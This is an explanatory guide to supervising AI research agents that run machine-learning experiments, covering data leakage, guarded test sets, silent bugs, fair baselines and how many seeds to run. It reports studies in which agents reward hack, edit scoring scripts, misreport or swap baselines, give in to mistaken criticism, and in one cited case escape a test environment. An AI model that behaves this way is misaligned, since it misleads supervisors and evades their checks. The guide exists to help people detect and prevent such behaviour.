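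Related records can do as much damage as duplicates, even though no two files match. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment that split the same set of brain scans in two ways. Accuracy was 94% when slices from the same patient could fall into both training and test data, but 66% when each patient's slices stayed together. The network had probably learned to recognise patients as well as the disease. The supervisor therefore needs to split by patient, or by video in the animal example. In one of the three tasks in *BAITBENCH*, the same sources supplied both training and test rows. Its judges found reward hacking in 82.5% of their decisions on that task, more than on either of the others.

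The supervisor should split time-ordered data by date. A random split would let a model that forecasts next month's electricity demand learn from data recorded after the month it is tested on.

An agent can tune on the test set even when the data has no flaws, by keeping whichever variant scores better on the test items. Each evaluation looks legitimate in the code, and the problem appears only when someone counts the evaluations. This inflates the reported score in the same way as reporting the best of many runs.

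Finally, a model may have seen the test items before the project began. An agent might start from a downloaded image model whose training data included some of the test photographs, or the language model behind the agent might have memorized a well-known benchmark. Splitting the data again can't fix this. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) prohibited downloaded models on tasks where this could happen. They note that using test data collected after the language model's training ended would address the remaining risk more directly.

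Automatic tools cover only part of this list. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a code editor extension that checks data analysis notebooks for overlapping splits, preprocessing leaks and repeated use of test data. Because it works from the code, it is unlikely to detect that two differently named photographs show the same wolf.

### Four ways to guard a held-out set

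The simplest protection is to let the agent work with validation data and keep the test data elsewhere. Validation scores cannot replace the final test, however. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment on a set of machine-learning contests in which picking each final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medal-winning entries by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to repeated use of the validation data. Some of the gap is unavoidable because choosing by test score also rewards entries that were merely lucky on the test.

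Supervisors have four main ways to obtain a score that the agent's choices haven't distorted:

| Guard | What it prevents or exposes | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A split the agent never receives | Training or tuning on the test data | Duplicates and related records across the split; items seen in pretraining | The split is no longer fresh once its scores guide further work |
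| A scoring service with limited queries | Copying test labels, and much of the tuning to chance | Slow tuning through the scores it returns | Someone must run it, and the agent learns less from each attempt |
| A reusable holdout | Tuning through many queries | Leaks already present in the data | Noisier answers, more test data and a limit on use |
| Fresh data collected afterwards | Tuning on the old data, and pretraining overlap if the data are new enough | Records related to the training data, unless the supervisor excludes them | Collection, labelling and delay |

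Keeping a test split that the agent never receives takes little effort and should be the default. *BAITBENCH* shows how such a split can expose an exploit. On its task with no real pattern to learn, solutions that the judges classified as reward hacking scored a median of 25 percentage points higher on the public test data than on a hidden split. For the other solutions, the difference was half a point. The judges saw the hidden scores, so their classifications aren't independent of this difference, but any supervisor would notice a gap of 25 points.

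The hidden split is useful only as long as its results don't influence the agent's later decisions. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) keeps the test examples and scores in a separate record, which the agents don't use for their memory or to rank methods. If test results do guide a revision, the revised method needs fresh test data. A supervisor can turn her test set into validation data without noticing, by telling her agent that the test result was disappointing and asking it to try again. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies of systems described as improving themselves and found that only 60% reported results on tasks that had played no part in choosing between versions.

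A scoring service lets the agent submit models and receive scores without seeing the test items. In theory, the agent could still use the scores to adapt to the test set. Bertran and colleagues found little sign of this when they ran Claude agents on eight datasets. Over as many as several hundred attempts, validation scores stayed close to scores on data the agents never saw. The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether each model had beaten the previous best.

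Yes-or-no answers also permit a mathematical guarantee. The agent's choice of model can depend on the scoring data only through the history of answers, and there are only so many possible histories. If N histories could have led to a given model, n is the number of scoring examples and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at most

√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ).

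With 5,000 examples, 50 queries and a 5% chance of error shared among seven improvements, the limit is 2.4 points for the first accepted model and 4.7 for the seventh. About 14 million histories could have produced that seventh model. Bertran and colleagues observed smaller differences, between 0 and 1.9 points. A tighter version of the formula can roughly halve the limits, but that is still a weak guarantee for someone trying to confirm a gain of 0.8 points.

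When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The researchers then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method no longer than 128 tokens (short pieces of text), and asked it to reproduce each result. It fell short for all 38 inflated results and for 6 of the other 64, so as a check for severe overfitting, this test had a recall of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. However, the researchers had deliberately made overfitting easy to provoke.

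*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good final score can conceal individual changes that don't help. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the same 2,000 examples were used every time to choose which change to keep. When the rule was to keep whichever change gained most, 75 of the roughly 390 changes accepted over 30 repetitions, about a fifth, seemed to help but did nothing or did harm. The final classifier was still 7.04 points better than the original, and the reused examples overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. That is acceptable if the supervisor wants a better classifier, but not if the supervisor wants to know whether a particular change, such as blurring, helps.

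Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only which change it accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. It judges a change by the examples on which the old and new versions disagree. Suppose the blurred and baseline classifiers disagree on 300 of the 5,000 photographs, with the blurred one right on 170 and the baseline on 130, a gain of 0.8 points. If blurring made no difference, a split at least that favourable would occur about 1.2% of the time, which is convincing for a single planned comparison. But if blurring were the tenth idea tried, with one idea per round and none accepted so far, REUSE would require a probability of about 0.02% or less, so it would reject the change. In the experiment, REUSE accepted no false improvements and reached almost the same final gain, 7.02 points. However, the experiment covered one classification task with a weak proposer, and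 a better proposer might adapt to the answers more cleverly.

Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015 for analysts who need to consult the same data many times. A program holds the test data and compares each model's score on them with its score on the training data. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test items. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added and counts this toward a fixed limit. The method suits long searches better than single experiments like the blur test, where noise could hide a gain of 0.8 points. Modern neural networks also tend to score far higher on their training data than on other data, so they could reach the limit quickly. Comparing the test score with the validation score instead would probably work better for them.

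Collecting the test data after the agent finishes its work gives the strongest protection. The statistical guarantee in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires the supervisor to freeze the candidate before collecting the sample used to judge it. The economics study also assembled its test set, held-back forecasts for 2017 to 2025, after the search had ended. But most of those figures already existed, and an agent with internet access could have downloaded them. The study therefore advises cutting off internet access during the search or restricting the files that the agent can open.

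A lower score on fresh data doesn't prove that the agent overfitted. Bertran and colleagues describe earlier research that built new test sets for two famous image collections. Models scored noticeably lower on the new photographs, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. In the blur experiment, the supervisor should test both the baseline and the blurred classifier on the fresh photographs and compare the gain from blurring with the gain on the original test set. If both classifiers' scores fall by four points, the new photographs are probably harder, and the effect of blurring may be intact.

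### Tampering with the evaluation

Hiding the test data doesn't help if the agent can rewrite the program that calculates the score. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested two defences on three machine-learning tasks in which the scoring script sat in the same folder as the agent's code. One calculated the score with an untouched copy of the script kept elsewhere, and the other stopped the training code from opening test files. A scripted attacker always got past the first defence alone by reading the test data, and the second alone by altering the score. It failed only when both were in place.

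Agents that were not told to cheat edited the scoring process in half of their attempts and never opened the test data during training. Calculating the score from the untouched copy stopped the edits from having any effect, but raised the typical running time by 25 to 31%. The figure of one half is weak evidence about current agents, partly because the models were small and old. Two agent designs also each supplied half of the attempts, so one design may have edited the scoring process every time and the other never.

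Much more capable agents can affect systems well outside their own folder, not just a script in it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) cites a case from July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

For the blur experiment, the supervisor can have the agent hand over its ten trained models and score them herself, with her own script, on a machine the agent can't access. This is safer than relying on a record of which files the agent opened. Atinafu and Cohen's record, for example, could miss files opened by a second program that the agent's code started.

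## Finding bugs that do not crash the program

If the supervisor scores the trained models herself, she is protected from a tampered score, but not from a bug in the training code. Suppose the agent's program paired a quarter of the training photographs with the wrong labels. Her script would accurately measure a classifier that is worse than it should be, and she could not tell from the score that anything had gone wrong.

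Machine-learning code fails silently largely because training compensates for mistakes. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. The network can still learn if some of the labels are wrong, and if one part of it does nothing, the other parts adapt to work without it. A classifier with such a bug might reach perhaps 88% accuracy instead of 92%, and nobody can tell that 88% is too low because nobody knew the right figure in advance.

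The fault may also lie outside the agent's code. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, and 74% of them had been there for more than three years. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes another silent bug in GCViT, an image classifier from a popular collection of ready-made models. The classifier's prediction for one photograph depended partly on which other photographs were processed with it. An agent using this model could get a different accuracy by scoring more photographs at once.

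### What five common bugs do to the score

An ordinary clean-up step can misalign labels. Suppose it removes an unreadable file about four-fifths of the way through the 5,000 test photographs, but leaves that file's label in the list of labels. Each later photograph is then paired with the label of the one before it. Python raises no error, because its usual way of pairing two lists stops at the end of the shorter one. A classifier that is right 92% of the time would score 92% on the first 4,000 photographs but about 10% on the rest, or 75.6% overall. If the photographs were sorted by animal, most neighbours would share a label and the bug would barely change the score.

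Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. The program should turn it off for testing. If it stays on, the score is usually too low, and it changes each time someone scores the same model. This does the most harm when it affects only one of the models being compared. If dropout lowered the baseline's score by 1.5 points, and the agent's new evaluation code turned it off only for the blurred classifier, the reported gain would be 2.3 points instead of 0.8.

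A bug can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the agent adds a module, a block of extra weights, to the network. The program normally calculates each weight's gradient, which indicates how to change the weight to lower the loss. If a line of code cuts the module off from the loss, its weights receive no gradient and keep their initial random values. The rest of the network learns to work around them, the score ends up close to the baseline's, and the agent reports that the idea doesn't help.

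Language models process texts in batches, and the program adds meaningless padding tokens to the shorter texts to make them all the same length. Suppose a batch is 60% real tokens and 40% padding, and the average loss on the real tokens is 3.0. Padding is trivial to predict, so its loss soon falls close to zero, and the average over all tokens is about 1.8. A method whose batches contain more padding than the baseline's will then show a lower loss even if it predicts the real tokens no better.

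When an agent tests a language model over the internet, some calls time out or return an error, and a carelessly written scoring program counts the empty answers as wrong. Suppose a baseline and a new method are both right on 80% of the questions they answer. Each makes 500 calls, but 5 fail for the baseline and 40 fail for the new method, because its prompts are longer. The baseline then scores 79.2% and the new method 73.6%, and the whole gap comes from failed calls.

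### Five tests to demand, in order

The supervisor can require five tests before the main runs begin. The first two take seconds or minutes, and if either fails, the results of the longer tests mean little.

| Test | Expected result in the blur experiment | Bugs it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the loss before any training | About 2.303 | Wrong number of classes; losses added up instead of averaged |
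| Train on one small batch until the network has memorised it | Loss near zero, and every part of the network has changed | A learning rate of zero; a module that receives no gradient |
| Shuffle the labels, then run everything | About 10% accuracy | Answers reaching the classifier by another route; a broken scoring program |
| Switch the method off and keep the seed | The baseline's score, 91.0% for seed 1 | Dropout left on for one method; any other accidental difference |
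| Run data with a known answer | The known answer | Misaligned labels; padding in the average; failed calls counted as wrong |

The usual loss for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. An untrained network should give each of K classes a probability of about 1/K, so the expected initial loss is about ln K, or 2.303 for ten classes. A loss of 6.9 is ln 1,000, which suggests that the agent kept an output layer made for a thousand classes. A loss of 147 is 64 times 2.303, so the program probably adds up the losses of 64 photographs. However, Gwardys found that some standard image networks start at two to six times ln K because of how their designers set the initial weights. The test also doesn't apply to an output layer that is already trained.

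An ordinary image network should easily memorise 20 photographs, even if their labels are wrong. If it can't, the training code is broken. But a network can often memorise them even when some of its parts aren't being trained, so the agent should also compare the weights before and after training. Any part that hasn't changed needs an explanation, such as a decision to keep it fixed.

The agent has to shuffle the labels before any other processing. If it chooses its input features using all the labels and shuffles afterwards, the test can't reveal that leak. With 5,000 validation photographs, chance rarely moves the accuracy outside 9 to 11%, so a score of 15% is a clear sign of a problem. The test doesn't detect duplicates that were in the collection from the start, because shuffling usually gives the two copies different labels.

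With the blur strength set to zero, the blur-first program should behave exactly like the baseline. Small rounding differences can build up on some processors, so the agent should compare the losses over the first hundred steps as well as the final scores. A new module can cause a false alarm, because creating it uses random numbers and changes every random choice that follows. The test can also reveal that the seed has no effect. Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, found a published audio program that accepts a seed but never passes it on, so two runs with the same seed divide the data differently. The agent should then turn the blur back on. If the losses still match the baseline's at every step, the blur function never ran.

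The supervisor should supply the data with known answers herself. She could make 1,000 plain pictures in ten colours, one colour for each label, shuffle them and add a few unreadable files. A working program will classify nearly all the pictures correctly, while misaligned labels will lower the score. To test the scoring code alone, she can give it 100 prepared answers, of which 70 are right, 20 are wrong and 10 are failed calls. If it reports 70% without mentioning the failures, it is counting failed calls as wrong answers. To check the padding, she can score the same texts again with extra padding, which should not change the loss. The body-clock program in the collection by Fei and colleagues, which gave the same time for every sample, would have failed immediately on samples with known times.

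The shuffled-label test takes a full training run and the switched-off test takes up to one more, so the brief should include both in the compute budget.

### How many bugs such tests catch

Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 103 ready-made models and tried several checks on the 1,411 faulty versions. A check caught a bug if it failed on the faulty version but passed on the original. Running one training step caught 3% of the bugs, and training on one batch caught 24%. The tool torchtest2, which runs 18 checks in about a second, caught 78%. The table gives some of the results. For the 18 checks, it includes warnings as well as failures.

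| Planted bug | Caught by training on one batch | Caught by the 18 checks |
|---|---|---|
| The learning rate is zero | 89% | 100% |
| Training never updates the last layer | 5% | 100% |
| No gradient gets past the middle of the network | 0% | 99% |
| The model ignores the mask that marks padding | 0% | 96% |
| The network mixes up samples within a batch | 0% | 83% |
| Dropout stays on at test time | 0% | 73% |
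| All weights start ten times too large | 0% | 34% |

The 24% figure probably understates what memorising a batch can reveal, because Gwardys required the loss to fall by only a tenth within 100 steps, whereas a network that has memorised a batch has a loss near zero. Even a strict version of the test would miss some bugs, such as dropout left on at test time, which has no effect on training.

The 78% may overstate how well the tool works, since Gwardys wrote both the checks and the bugs. The figure did hold up on 191 models that had played no part in the tool's development. A harder test used real bugs, from 28 PyTorch problems that other researchers had reproduced from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Nine of these were silent bugs. The tool could check for only three of them, and it flagged all three. The other six were in the code around the model, and included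 a program that shuffled inputs and labels separately. The known-answer test can catch that kind of bug because it runs the whole program.

Another approach is to monitor training as it happens. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) did this with rules drawn from a catalogue of common mistakes. TrainCheck (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead records runs known to be correct, works out rules that hold in them, and raises an alarm when a new run breaks one. According to Gwardys, it caught 18 of 20 real silent errors, which mostly arose in libraries, compilers or training spread across several processors. TrainCheck needs a correct run to learn from, which a supervisor has if she has already checked her baseline. A new method changes training on purpose, so it will probably break some rules even if it is correct.

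### How well reading the code works

Some mistakes are easier to find by reading the code alongside the report. If the agent's code sharpens every photograph and the report never mentions it, all five tests may still pass. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) measured how well AI models find such mismatches. Its 92 real cases came from reproduction attempts and complaints on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In one case, the code squeezed two values into the range from 0 to 1 before using them, a step missing from the paper. The best of the 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the mismatches when given each paper with its code.

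The mismatches that the models reported were mostly real. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the output for 20 papers by hand and found that 88% of GPT-5's reports were correct. But GPT-5 found only 51% of the known mismatches, so a supervisor should take a warning seriously and treat a clean result as weak evidence that the code matches the paper. The models did worst when the code contained something important that the paper left out, as it would if a researcher used a trick without disclosing it. They also did worse on longer inputs, so it probably helps to give an auditor one part of the code at a time.

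Newer systems find more of these mismatches. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had some agents start from a paper's claims and look for the matching code, while others started from the code and looked for its description in the paper. With GPT-5.4, this method found 80.4% of the same 92 mismatches, compared with 58.7% for a single agent, and about 94% of the reports they scored were correct. But Baumgärtner and Gurevych had left plain bugs out of their collection, so neither study shows how often an auditor would notice a bug such as dropout left on at test time.

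When auditors look for flaws in the method itself, false alarms become a bigger problem. For *The replication trap* (2026), Chelate and Heuer planted flaws in statistical scripts. According to Dong's *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), AI reviewers almost always found the planted flaws but also flagged 17 to 50% of the correct scripts. Dong's paper describes a similar trade-off between recall and false alarms in its own auditor. If 20 of 100 scripts had flaws, a reviewer with those error rates would raise about 20 correct warnings and 14 to 40 false ones. Real flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones. In SciCoQA, GPT-5 found 70% of the artificial mismatches, though it had written them itself.

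The wording of the request can greatly affect which bugs an AI auditor finds. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) gave an auditor code that tests trading strategies on past prices, with 48 flawed cases and 48 sound ones. Under an open-ended prompt, the auditor flagged 35 of the flawed cases and 45 of the sound ones, so its warnings were no use for identifying flawed code. Under a closed prompt, it flagged all 48 flawed cases and 10 sound ones. Under a third prompt, labelled "clean-warn", it flagged all the flawed cases and none of the sound ones. These results cover only one kind of code, but they are a good reason to ask narrow questions. For example, a supervisor can ask which lines remove photographs and whether the same lines remove the labels, or where the code turns off dropout.

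Samsonau's tool automates this by asking a small AI model 66 yes-or-no questions about known mistakes. It was right 97.7% of the time on files written to test it. On code from published papers that Samsonau had held out, only 54% of its warnings were correct, and only 11% of its warnings about mistakes in training code were. Another AI model decided which warnings were correct, so these percentages are rough. The tool did better on one common leak, the use of test data in preprocessing. In notebooks that people had labelled, it found every case, and 65% of its warnings about this leak were correct.

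AI reviewers can also find silent bugs that people miss, especially when they run the code as well as read it. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers caught data loaded in reverse order. They also caught an evaluation that ran on simulated data instead of real data, which made the reported score meaningless.

### Why the agent's own tests can miss its mistakes

Agents often write unit tests, which compare the output of small parts of a program with expected results. These tests catch slips in the code, but the agent chooses the expected results, so if it misunderstands the instructions, the tests can contain the same mistake as the code. Suppose the supervisor asks the agent to blur the photographs during the first ten passes through the training data, and the agent takes this to mean the first ten batches. It writes code that stops blurring after ten batches and a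 unit test that checks for this, so the test passes. With 64 photographs in a batch, the network has processed 640 blurred pictures instead of 400,000.

Dong cites two earlier studies that fit this pattern. Konstantinou and colleagues (2024) found that AI-generated tests tend to capture what a program does instead of what its author intended, and Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that most errors in generated tests are in the expected value. The completeness check that Claude Fable 5 wrote in *Into the Unknown* had the same weakness, because it took its list of expected runs from the program it was checking.

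Vague instructions make shared mistakes more likely, because a second agent that reads them may well make the same guess as the first. In Dong's main experiment, auditors from three model families all missed the same 57 faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these cases the instructions did not specify what the program should do.

The expected results should therefore come from a source other than the agent. In the five tests, 2.303 comes from mathematics, 91.0% from the baseline's run, and the coloured pictures from the supervisor. She should write these values down before the agent starts on the code and look at the raw test output herself.

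### When the criticism is wrong

Checking can also introduce bugs. *CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent analyses climate data and a panel of AI reviewers from different model families criticises its work. One of the system's failures was "sycophantic regression", in which an agent gives in to mistaken criticism and makes correct work worse. Others were demands for revision that nobody resolved and placeholder code that the agent submitted for review.

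The system already had safeguards against bad code and bad criticism. One program inspects each piece of code before it runs. It flags, for example, a variable that is named after a climate model's output but gets its values from a random-number generator. Every run also prints summary statistics, such as the minimum, mean and maximum, which go to the reviewers. The agent is told to reject any criticism that contradicts these statistics, however authoritative it sounds. The failure occurred anyway, so this instruction is not enough.

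Before the agent changes working code, a supervisor can require the reviewer to supply a small test that fails on the current version, not just an argument. The agent should keep that version and repeat the five tests after the change. Suppose two reviewers of the blur experiment insist that the scoring code is off by one because they wrongly believe the label file numbers the animals from 1 instead of 0. If the agent adds 1 to every label, accuracy on the coloured pictures drops from nearly 100% to zero, and the supervisor can restore the old version.

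## Checking the baseline and the size of the gain

A gain can be misleading even when the code has no bugs, because the gain is the difference between two scores and the baseline score may be too low. Agents and human researchers usually put most of their effort into the new method, so the baseline can be weak through neglect. The supervisor therefore needs to check whether the comparison is fair to the baseline, and then whether the gain is larger than chance alone would produce.

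### How a baseline goes wrong

The most common fault is probably unequal tuning. Tuning means choosing training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) used the same automatic search to choose settings for several language model designs. The LSTM, a design from the 1990s, did better than the newer designs that had supposedly overtaken it.

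The new method may also get better components than the baseline. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) re-examined four years of work on training networks to place similar images close together. One widely cited paper had claimed huge gains but used a stronger ready-made network than its competitors. On a collection of car photographs, that network scored 43.5% before any further training, compared with 33.9% for the competitors' network. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and tuned each one properly, most performed about equally.

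Unequal tuning is still common. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) studied optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight updates. Many papers had claimed that a new optimizer trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. But several of those papers ran AdamW with settings from an old recipe, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast for a small model. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for the largest models tested.

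A baseline can also lose because the agent trains it for less time than the new method. Both methods need to finish their planned training before they are compared, because Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, when the learning rate falls.

Copying the baseline's score from a paper saves compute but can make the comparison unfair, because scores depend on the evaluation program. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites a case in which the same language model scored 63.7 on a well-known knowledge test with one program and 48.8 with another. An agent that copied the lower score and evaluated its own method with the first program could report a gain of about 15 points even if the method made no difference.

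The baseline and the new method may also be scored on different questions if the code drops failed runs. Masters and colleagues audited how 50 popular code repositories handle these failures. In 31 of 51 cases, the code dropped them without showing how many. If the new method fails more often than the baseline on long questions, dropping those failures leaves it with an easier test.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, which trains language models through rewards, with official or standardized results for the same models. Most of the papers reported far too low a score for the untrained model. In quite a few cases, the trained model's score was below the untrained model's correctly measured score. Training may have taught these models mainly to write answers in the format the scoring program expected. Some of the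 official results came from prompts that included worked examples, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

Agents also build on baselines that they have failed to reproduce. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, one agent's version of a baseline scored 54.21%, compared with 61.4% in the paper. The agent recorded both figures and carried on. Another agent replaced the method it was supposed to measure with one that was easier to implement, then reported the substitute's score. In the heating-load example from Fei and colleagues, the agent noted that such neural networks typically explain more than 60% of the variation in the data, but its own explained 7.6%, barely better than always predicting the average.

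In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues found that 12 of the 15 submissions with misreported baselines came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. That is encouraging for supervisors who use stronger agents, but a baseline can be reported correctly and still be weak.

### Giving both methods the same chance

The agent should reproduce the published baseline score before it writes any code for the new method. If its score falls short by more than the usual variation between runs, it should stop and find out why. The cause may be an undocumented detail. For example, Musgrave and colleagues found that the code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training. The paper never mentioned this step, which added 2 points on one dataset, according to a comment in the code. The supervisor should ask for the original code where it exists, and check the published score against a second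 source, because the published score may be too low.

The blur experiment has no published score to reproduce because the animal photographs are the supervisor's own. The agent can instead run the baseline code on a public image collection where the same network's accuracy is known. If the network reaches that accuracy, the code is probably sound, and the agent can switch to the animal photographs.

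Both methods need the same tuning budget, meaning the same number of trials and the same compute for each trial. The brief for the blur experiment instead sets aside nine runs to choose the length of the blurring and none to tune the baseline. The supervisor should add nine runs for the baseline, perhaps to try three learning rates with three seeds each.

Optimizers compared on an equal budget may still need different settings. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW works best at about 0.1. Weight decay is a setting that keeps weights small. Using 0.1 for both would look fair but would put Lion at a disadvantage.

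Agents tend to tune too little unless someone asks them to. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), adding explicit tuning advice to an agent called AIDE improved its scores in 7 of 9 machine-learning contests. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) gives an idea of how many trials are enough. It tried up to 200 combinations of settings for each method on control tasks, such as steering a simulated robot. Most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but on tasks with continuous controls the ranking of the methods took longer to settle. A search can therefore find good settings for two methods before it shows which method is better. Most supervisors can't run 50 trials per method, so they should treat a narrow win after a short search as provisional.

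Both methods should then run through the same program, with a switch that turns the new idea on or off. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) is a good example. For tasks that involve training, its baseline is the code already in the repository, rerun on the same hardware with the same twelve-hour budget and scoring program, so the two sides differ only in the code the agent changed.

If the methods use language models, their prompts have to match too. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested ShinkaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly improves computer programs. On a problem about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve found the best known result in three out of three runs when its prompt contained expert hints, and in one out of three without them. A competing method tested without those hints would look worse for a reason unrelated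 to the method.

Gideoni and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve and two very simple methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method the same minimal prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. One simple method sampled many programs from the language model and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other also gave the model some of its earlier working programs, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve showed no clear advantage to justify its added complexity, but it had only one run per problem, so the results don't show that the simple methods are better.

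Supervisors can have a second agent build a simple baseline cheaply. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, gave Claude Opus 5 the data from 36 published studies that had introduced deep-learning methods, mostly in biology and other natural sciences. The agent wrote one script per attempt, with 30 minutes to run on ordinary processors and no ready-made networks. They measured each result as

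(agent's score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score),

where the trivial score comes from something like always guessing the most common answer. The median was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the agent's baseline matched or beat the published method.

That percentage can make a useful gain look negligible. In the blur experiment, guessing scores 10%, so the ordinary baseline achieves (91.2 − 10) / (92.0 − 10), or 99%, of the blurred classifier's advantage over guessing, but the remaining 0.8 points might still be useful. The 12 ties and wins are more informative. The agent could read the published score for most of the tasks, but not the test answers, and Ellington and colleagues could not reconstruct every task exactly. A tie is therefore a reason to re-examine a study but does not refute it by itself.

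A tuning-only control helps show where a gain came from. The agent gets the same time and processors as in the main experiment but may change only the settings. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran this control with Claude Opus 4.6 on scientific machine-learning tasks. The tuning-only agent performed well below the unrestricted one on every benchmark where both ran, so most of the gain came from something other than better settings. Half of the study's 20 baselines had already been tuned by their original authors.

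The report should give both absolute scores next to any relative gain. Going from 91.2% to 92.0% is a gain of 0.8 percentage points, a 0.9% relative increase in accuracy and a 9% reduction in errors. All three are correct, and an agent aiming for a striking abstract will report the last. Absolute scores also let a reader spot cases like the "9.8×" improvement between two detectors, neither of which worked.

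### How many seeds the comparison needs

Even a fair comparison will usually show some difference, because each run involves chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports training one configuration of a language model three times, changing only the seed. The scores varied by more than the effect of any change tested to the data or training recipe. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but a single run of each recipe would have been misleading.

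A supervisor can calculate how many seeds she needs for each method, or arm, of the comparison:

n = 2s²(z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of scores across seeds, and d is the smallest gain she wants to detect. The two z values come from the normal distribution and set the accepted risks of error. The value of z<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96 for a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and z<sub>β</sub> is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size d (80% power).

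Suppose the scores have a spread of 1.2 points and the supervisor wants to detect a gain of 1.0 point. Then n = 2 × 1.44 × 7.85 / 1.0 = 22.6, so she needs 23 seeds per arm, or 46 runs. The number rises with the square of the precision she wants:

| Gain to detect (points) | Seeds per arm at a spread of 1.2 points |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 91 |

With five seeds per arm and the same spread, she could reliably detect only gains of about 2.1 points or more. If she found no clear difference, a real gain of 1.0 point would still be quite possible.

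In the blur experiment the spread is only about 0.28 points. To detect a gain of 0.5 points, the threshold in the brief, the formula gives five seeds per arm, which is what the brief allows. But the formula treats the spread as known, and having to estimate it from the runs adds about one seed per arm. An estimate from a few runs is also very uncertain. If five runs show a spread of 1.2 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.4, so the supervisor should recalculate as pilot results come in. She should fix the final number of seeds before comparing the arms, and the agent must report every seed, because keeping only the best ones would show a gain even if there were none.

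Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The agent runs both methods with the same seed, so they share random choices such as the order of the photographs, and the supervisor analyses the differences within each pair. If n is the number of seeds per arm needed without pairing, and r is the correlation between the paired scores, the number of pairs needed is n(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5, 23 seeds per arm become 12 pairs, plus about two more to allow for uncertainty in the spread of the differences.

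Pairing by seed narrows the interval only if the two classifiers' scores tend to rise and fall together. In the blur experiment, seed 3 gave the baseline its lowest score and the blurred classifier its highest. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.1 to 1.5 points with pairing and 0.4 to 1.2 without it. Five pairs are too few to show whether the scores really tend to move in opposite directions or did so here by chance. The supervisor should choose the method of analysis beforehand, so that she isn't tempted to pick the narrower interval. Both intervals exclude zero, but both include gains below the 0.5-point threshold, so the experiment passed its own test without ruling out a gain too small to matter.

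Pairing by test item is usually more dependable, because a photograph that is hard for one classifier tends to be hard for the other. If the two classifiers disagree on 300 of the 5,000 test photographs, comparing them on the same photographs gives about the same precision as testing each on a separate set of 12,500. Pairing by test item reduces only the error from the choice of photographs, so the agent still needs several seeds to measure the variation from training.

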